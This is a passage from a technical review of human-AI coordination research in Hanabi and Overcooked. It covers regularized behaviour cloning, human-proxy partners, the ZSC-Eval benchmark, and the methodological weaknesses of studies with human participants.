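The researchers first trained clones with memory on these games. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. None of the recorded games had a score of zero, so the clones were reaching bad situations that the recordings didn't cover. Behavior cloning alone did not produce a reliable partner, even with tens of thousands of games.

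The researchers then continued training the clones by self-play with PPO, while penalizing them for moving away from human play. If $\pi_{\text{clone}}$ is the original clone and $\pi$ is the proxy, training minimizes

$$L(\pi)=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the PPO objective written as a loss. The second term is the regularization term:

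$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi\big)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid\tau)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid\tau)}{\pi(a\mid\tau)}$$

The penalty is zero when the proxy's probabilities match the clone's, and it becomes large when the proxy almost never does what people usually do. Suppose the clone gives a color hint 90% of the time and a number hint 10% of the time. A proxy that splits evenly between the two has a penalty of 0.37, while one that gives the number hint 99% of the time has a penalty of 3.82. If both hints work equally well between copies of the proxy, the reward is the same for either, so the penalty pushes the proxy toward the human convention. A move that loses the game still reduces the reward so much that the proxy learns to avoid it.

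To see how much the penalty matters, the researchers trained two-player agents from one clone with different values of $\lambda$. These are some of the results:

| $\lambda$ | Human moves predicted correctly | Perfect scores in 5,000 games | Zero scores in 5,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 67% | 1,166 | 113 |

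The original clone predicted 67%. Without the penalty, the agent learned to play well with its copy but lost many of the human conventions it had started with and played badly with the clone. A moderate penalty preserved most of the conventions and produced the strongest play. The researchers used penalty values between 0.1 and 0.3 for the final proxies.

### How human the proxies are

When paired with copies of themselves, the finished proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points in two-player games, and 20.9 and 21.2 in three-player games. They almost never scored zero. The researchers checked in three ways that the proxies still played like people.

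The researchers also paired the proxies with the original clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 with copies of itself but 18.9 with two proxies, so the proxies could apparently still play by its conventions. In human games held out from training, the two-player proxies predicted 63% of moves correctly, 3 and 8 percentage points lower than their clones. Proxies and people also gave hints at almost the same rate and had almost the same amount of information about the cards they played.

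The researchers also went through one game move by move and found that the proxies followed the H-Group conventions 88% of the time. Many of the proxies' mistakes came from applying the wrong convention, as a person might.

All this evidence comes from the same community and mostly concerns what players do when nothing unusual happens. The researchers haven't tested the proxies with real people, which they acknowledge would be the proper validation. The proxies also represent skilled players of one school. The recorded two-player games averaged 23.1 points, while the Board Game Arena games that Hu's group used in a 2022 study averaged 15.9.

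### Scores with the proxies

The researchers published 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. In each set, 1,000 games are for training and the rest are for validation. The researchers keep the other recordings and the proxies private so that nobody can train an agent on them. Teams that register an experiment in advance get 1,000 games with the proxies in each setting.

The first results include agents trained with no human data, with the 1,000 public training games, and with the full dataset:

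| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Clone-trained | 1,000 | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Regularized self-play | 1,000 | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
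| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Clone-trained | Full dataset | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Human proxies | Full dataset | 22.76 | 20.86 |

An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play, which uses self-play partners of different skill levels, did much worse than the clone-trained agent in two-player games. Each of its 36 partners had probably developed its own conventions, and an agent can learn to recognize all of them and still not understand an H-Group player's hints.

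DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025 that had no special training for Hanabi. Giving it a written description of the conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, which suggests that text can supply some of what recorded games do. But it played only 100 games per test, and the published example of its instructions at one point gives the team eight lives and three hint tokens instead of three lives and eight hint tokens. Its scores are weak evidence of what newer language models could do.

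### What 1,000 games are worth

There were far too few public games to train a good clone, and it averaged only 2.12 points with the two-player proxies. It was still a useful training partner. The clone-trained and self-play agents had the same type of network and learned by PPO, so the difference between their scores, about 9 points with two players and 5.5 with three, is a reasonable estimate of what the clone contributed. As in Overcooked, the clone-trained agent started with self-play and gradually switched to playing with the clone.

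Off-Belief Learning used no recorded games and still scored 1.6 points higher in two-player games. The researchers conclude that current methods make poor use of small human datasets. That seems right, although the comparison isn't quite fair to the clone-trained agent, which had no memory, unlike the already trained Off-Belief agent taken from the earlier study. Nobody has trained an agent by Off-Belief Learning and then used the 1,000 games to teach it the remaining conventions.

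With the full dataset, the clone-trained agent gained another 3.2 points with two players and 6.9 with three, and overtook Off-Belief Learning. These are the most favorable conditions for training on recorded games, because the agent's training partner and the proxies in the test had learned from the same games. The larger gain with three players makes sense because more of the conventions involve several people at once, but weak clones may be an equally important cause.

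Agents that predicted human moves better did not reliably score higher. Of the agents limited to 1,000 games, the clone predicted human moves best but scored lowest. The agent trained with the clone predicted them far worse, because it had learned to respond to human conventions rather than to play like a person.

### Large datasets and real people

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested large datasets with real people. They trained a clone on 235,000 games from Board Game Arena and a standard clone-trained agent to play with it. They also built a regularized agent in three steps:

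1. Improve the clone with a search that looks for better moves but favors human ones. Varying how strongly it favors them produces partners of different skill.
2. Train an agent with these partners. When it estimates future rewards, it assumes that its next action will be the one with the highest $Q(a)+\lambda\log\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)$, and it chooses its own actions in the same way.
3. Let the agent search ahead during real games to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

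In the second step, $\lambda$ was 0.1. For the agent to prefer a move that people make 1% of the time over one they make 50% of the time, its expected score must therefore be about 0.4 points higher. This discourages the agent from exploiting the clone's odd reactions. Other researchers have used this kind of regularization in agents for Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances. In the version they used, players can't talk and must infer one another's intentions from their moves. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* cites the Diplomacy work and the Hanabi study as evidence that regularized agents fit better with the conventions of the people they learned from.

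Hu's group had 56 people each play one game with a human expert, one with the clone-trained agent and one with the regularized agent, without knowing which was which. These are the average scores, leaving out a separate row for two newcomers:

| Player's own skill rating | With a human expert | With the clone-trained agent | With the regularized agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
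| Beginner (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Expert (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The researchers report that both agents outperformed the human experts. But the published standard errors are 1.3 to 1.5 points, so their leads of 2 to 3 points could easily be due to chance. The two agents did not differ significantly from each other either. In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents and averaged 22.23 points with the regularized agent and 21.21 with the clone-trained one ($p=.097$), which only suggests that regularization helped.

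The clearest difference is in the bottom row, where experts did far better with each other than with either agent, even though both agents had learned from more than 200,000 games. Hu's group suggests that expert players share a few well-known sets of conventions and tend to play on other websites, so the recordings contained few of their games. An agent trained on a large dataset learns the conventions of the people in it, and in Hanabi those may differ from those of the next person it plays with.

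## How the studies measure coordination with people

In the Hanabi experiments, an agent's score depended a good deal on whether it played with a proxy, a beginner or an expert. Researchers using Overcooked have also varied the test partners, kitchens, game lengths and agents they compare. The table lists their studies with real people and the highest-scoring agent in each. A dash marks a missing detail.

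| Study | Year | People | Design | Kitchens | Games per person | Clone-trained agent | Highest score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 2019 | 60 | Between subjects | 5 | 5 of 400 timesteps (1 minute) | Yes | Clone-trained |
| Strouse and colleagues | 2021 | 114 | Within subjects | 5 | 20 of 300 timesteps (1 minute) | Yes | Fictitious Co-Play |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2021 | — | Between subjects | 5 | — | No | Maximum entropy |
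| Yu and colleagues | 2023 | 60 | Within subjects | 5, one per person | 24 | No | HSP in two kitchens, near ties in three |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 145 | Within subjects | 2 | 14 of 400 timesteps (1 minute) | No | Maximum entropy in one kitchen, HSP in the other |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 2023 | 25 | Within subjects | 1 | — | No | CoMeDi |
| Yan and colleagues | 2023 | 20 | Within subjects | 5 | 30 of 1 minute | No | E3T |
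| Liang and colleagues | 2024 | 80 | Within subjects | 2 | 1-minute games | Yes | GAMMA with human-adaptive sampling |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 2025 | 40 | Within subjects | 2 | 6 | Yes | GOAT in one kitchen, a tie in the other |
| Jha and colleagues | 2025 | 80 | — | 2, one per person | — | No | E3T |
| Loo and colleagues | 2025 | 40 | Within subjects | 5 | 20 | No | Three-way tie |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 2025 | 119 | Within subjects | 3, one per person | 3 of 4 minutes | No | TALENTS |
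| Kang and colleagues | 2026 | 40 | Within subjects | 5 | 35 of 1 minute | No | State blocking |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | 73 | Within subjects | 2, one per person | 6 of 200 timesteps | No | Cross-Environment Co-Play |
| Biswas and colleagues | 2026 | 25 | Within subjects | Modified game | 20 of 40 timesteps | No | NestRL |

Only four of the 15 studies included a clone-trained agent, and it came first only in 2019. In most of the studies that introduced a method, the new method came first. Researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most time tuning it, so a win over older methods is weaker evidence than a win in a test run by someone else.

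Scores from different rows aren't comparable. Even one-minute games differ, because Carroll's group fit 400 timesteps into a minute and Strouse's group fit 300. An agent that acts at every timestep therefore made a third more moves per minute in Carroll's 2019 study, though people reacted no faster.

### Why a score with a human proxy can mislead

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers first test their agents with a human proxy. Strouse and colleagues also used such tests to choose which agents people would play with. A proxy that ranks agents incorrectly can therefore lead researchers to pick the wrong ones for the study.

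The usual stand-in for people has the same design as the clone used in training and draws on the same pool of players. An agent trained with the clone can therefore score well by handling quirks that both models have but people don't. Unlike people, the stand-in also can't learn to work around an agent's habits.

The proxies were also weak players in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. If the proxy in Counter Circuit rarely passes onions over the counter, an agent that does all the work itself may outscore one that is ready to cooperate. Their ranking could easily reverse with a person who does pass onions.

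Yu and colleagues checked whether clones play in as many different ways as the people they imitate. For each game in the 2019 recordings from three kitchens, they calculated each player's share of the onions put in pots and share of the soups delivered. They did the same for games played by clones and plotted the results together. The clones' games covered only a narrow part of the area that the human games covered.

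Averaging many players into one clone would produce this pattern. Suppose one cook in a recorded pair places 90% of the onions and the other places 10%. A clone trained on both places onions about as often as their average, unless its input distinguishes them. Two copies of the clone then share the onions roughly equally, unlike the recorded pair. An agent tested with this clone rarely encounters a partner who leaves nearly all the deliveries to it.

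Yu's group judged the coverage from the plots and reported no measure of it, and the two shares don't capture routes or timing. Each clone was trained on only half of the recorded games, so some of the missing variety may come from players who weren't in its training data.

### Whether proxies and people rank agents alike

When the differences between agents were large, the agents have mostly ranked the same with proxies as with people. In 2019, the clone-trained agent beat self-play with both kinds of partner. In 2021, Fictitious Co-Play beat self-play and the clone-trained agent with both. The maximum-entropy agent in Zhao's study and E3T in Yan's also came first with both.

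Results with proxies and results with people agree less about which of the better methods is best. Yu's group tested four agents with both kinds of partner in three kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, HSP led the next best agent by about 11 points with the proxies, averaged over both starting positions, but had no lead with people. In Counter Circuit, the maximum-entropy agent scored 3 points more than HSP with the proxies and 21 points less with people.

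Wang and colleagues found the same reversal in Counter Circuit with 145 people. Their proxy ranked the maximum-entropy agent first and HSP third, but the two swapped places in people's scores. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Wang's group built its software on Yu's, but they recruited different people. Both found that the proxy underrated HSP in a kitchen where clones are known to play badly.

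Testing with a cloned human is therefore useful for finding agents that will fail with people, but a lead of a few points in such a test is poor evidence that an agent will be the better partner for people. A clone that is a flawed test partner may still be useful in training. In Hanabi, a clone that was far too weak to be a good player still made a useful training partner.

### Choosing test partners by the response they need

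Wang's group built ZSC-Eval, a set of tests that uses artificial partners and needs no human recordings. As in HSP, each candidate partner has its own event weights and trains with a second agent that pursues only the game's reward. The second agent is an approximate best response to the candidate.

The program then selects up to 30 test partners from as many as 194 candidates. It compares the best responses to the candidates instead of the candidates themselves, because partners who behave differently can need the same response. For example, a fast cook and a slow cook who never deliver soup both need someone to deliver it, so selecting both would waste a place.

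For each best response $i$, it counts how often each kind of event happens in a game and puts the counts in a list $\theta_i$. The diversity of a set of partners is the determinant of a matrix $K$ that compares every pair of lists:

$$\text{BR-Div}=\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$$

Suppose each list contains only onions placed and soups delivered, scaled to length 1. The best response to each of the two cooks who never deliver is $(0,1)$, so the pair's diversity is $1\times1-1\times1=0$. The best response to a cook who never loads pots is $(1,0)$, so replacing one of the two with this cook raises the diversity to $1\times1-0\times0=1$, and the program picks the new pair. The program also adds earlier checkpoints of the chosen partners, with which the best response earns about half as much.

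ZSC-Eval also scores agents differently. A low score with a clumsy partner may be the best that anyone could do, so the program divides the agent's score with each partner $\mu_i$ by the score of that partner's best response:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi)=\operatorname*{IQM}_i\left(\frac{S(\pi,\mu_i)}{S(\mathrm{BR}(\mu_i),\mu_i)}\right)$$

IQM is the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results.

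Dividing each score by the best possible score with that partner can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose the best possible score is 80 with a weak partner and 300 with a strong one. Agent A scores 60 and 150, and agent B scores 40 and 180. B has the higher average score, 110 compared with 105. But A averages 62.5% of the best possible score (75% and 50%), while B averages 55% (50% and 60%).

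The interquartile mean makes the result less sensitive to a few unusual partners, but it also discards the worst quarter of the results. This can hide the kind of rare failure that Knott's group wrote its kitchen tests to find.

### How well ZSC-Eval matches people

Wang and colleagues ranked five agents by their scores with each test partner, then compared each ranking with the agents' ranking by score with people. The table shows the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

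| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

ZSC-Eval did no better than the proxy in Coordination Ring, so its advantage comes entirely from Counter Circuit. The comparison also leaves out two of the seven agents that people played with, E3T and Trajectory Diversity. With only five agents, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.6 or more about 17% of the time.

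ZSC-Eval may also favor HSP over the other methods, because HSP trains with partners made in much the same way as the test partners. HSP came first in 13 of the 27 benchmark comparisons, which covered nine kitchens and three population sizes. It also ranked first in Counter Circuit by people's scores, so the similarity between partners doesn't fully explain its ranking.

The benchmark also showed that the methods differed little in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where even self-play did well. The differences grew when Wang's group added more recipes or designed kitchens where the cooks had to interact more often. Larger training populations clearly helped only in the kitchens with several recipes. A study that averages over the five standard layouts may therefore find little difference between methods partly because some of the layouts are too easy.

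All the agents came closer to the best possible score with moderately skilled partners than with experts, and larger populations helped less with experts. Wang's group suggests that current methods don't produce enough different expert partners. An average score could hide the agents' weaker results with experts, because even a poorly coordinated team can score well when one player is an expert.

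The researchers also tried ZSC-Eval in a football simulation, where three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. Self-play reached 20% of the best possible score, E3T 66%, and the other five methods 75% to 81%. The test separated self-play from the rest, but the confidence intervals of the top five methods overlap too much to rank them.

### What scores leave out

Two agents can help a team equally and still differ in how pleasant they are to work with. In Strouse's study, participants scored about the same with the clone-trained agent as with another agent, but preferred the clone-trained one. In Jha's study, participants preferred another agent to E3T, even though they scored higher with E3T.

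Comments from Strouse's participants suggest what such ratings reflect. One participant, who moved more slowly than the agents, liked being able to hand tomatoes and plates to a partner instead of having it work independently. Another found it most efficient when the partner chose a role and stuck with it, leaving the other role to the participant. A third complained that some partners were so chaotic that "I could not find a way to adapt to them." An agent that constantly adjusts to its partner may please the first participant but annoy the third, because people also need to predict what the agent will do.

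McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied such impressions more directly in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. Social psychologists use "warmth" for how well-intentioned someone seems and "competence" for how able they seem to act on their intentions. The researchers had 501 people play with agents in Coins, a game where a player can gain at the other's expense. People's ratings of warmth and competence predicted which agents they preferred, even after the researchers accounted for the scores. In a further test, people chose whether to play the next game with the same agent or alone, and their impressions predicted this choice better than the scores did.

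This result may not carry over fully to Overcooked. An agent in Coins can be selfish, while two cooks always receive the same reward, so people have less reason to doubt a partner's intentions. But an agent that keeps blocking someone's way could still seem inconsiderate. An Overcooked study could also easily let people choose between playing with an agent and playing alone, at least in kitchens where one cook can make soup. Their choices would show whether they would use the agent, which a rating on a five-point scale can't show.

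Wang's group told participants that they would rank the agents "according to their performance" and showed them the score during play. The group reports that the rankings were consistent with the scores. But participants may have ranked the agents by the scores they remembered, so the agreement doesn't show that the highest-scoring agents were also the most pleasant partners.

Small samples make preferences hard to measure. Yu's group had 12 participants per kitchen and subtracted the share who preferred one agent from the share who preferred the other. If eight participants prefer the first agent and four prefer the second, the result is 0.33. If one participant switched from the first to the second, it would fall to 0.17.

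### How design choices affect the verdict

Excluding games can change a study's result. In a 2019 study, the significance of the lead over self-play depended on whether 41 games were removed. Researchers can reduce this problem by setting the exclusion rules before they see any games and by reporting results with and without the excluded games.

The quality of the competing agents often matters more. Yu's group, for example, built its own versions of older methods. For the maximum-entropy agent, the group added a memory, increased the population from 15 to 36 and based each update on games with many partners instead of one. The new agent scored about 110 with the proxies in Counter Circuit, where the best published score had been about 55. If the group had compared HSP with that published score, HSP would have seemed about twice as good as the older methods.

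E3T's results also depend on who builds and tests it. Wang's group left out the network that predicts the partner's next action, which they said made the comparison fair. This reduced version came fifth or sixth of seven in 19 of the 27 benchmark comparisons, while E3T scored highest with people in Jha's study. Some of that difference may come from the benchmark's use of artificial partners, but the benchmark also didn't test the full method.

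Participants and their pay also affect the results. Over 90% of the people in Yu's study had never played Overcooked, compared with about half in Wang's. Beginners may make an agent look better than it is, since Wang's group found that agents had more trouble taking full advantage of expert partners. Strouse's group accepted only people who had completed at least 20 studies on the recruitment site with a 95% approval rate, so its participants were used to following instructions. Most of their pay was the bonus for soups, which gave them a reason to tolerate an annoying partner and ignore their own cooking preferences.

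Wang's group paid participants an extra 5 yuan if they scored 160 or more with at least one agent in a kitchen. Someone who reached 160 early could earn nothing more by trying hard with the remaining agents in that kitchen. The agents appeared in random order, so the bonus shouldn't systematically favor any of them, but it adds noise to the comparison.

The kitchen layout can determine which skill a study measures. If Gessler's group is right about the standard layouts, a high score in one of them is weak evidence that an agent can work with people when each partner knows something the other doesn't.

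Finally, most of the games are very short. Judging from the average bonus, Strouse's participants and their partners served about 3.4 soups per game, so one badly timed collision could greatly reduce the score. A minute also gives people little time to learn an agent's habits. This suits a test of cooperation between strangers, but the agents' ranking might change if people played with them for an hour. In the study by Biswas's group, the winner's lead grew over five episodes.

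Short studies also miss rare failures. If an agent breaks down in one game out of 50, about two-thirds of people who play 20 games with it will never see the problem. Someone who worked with the agent every day would soon run into it.
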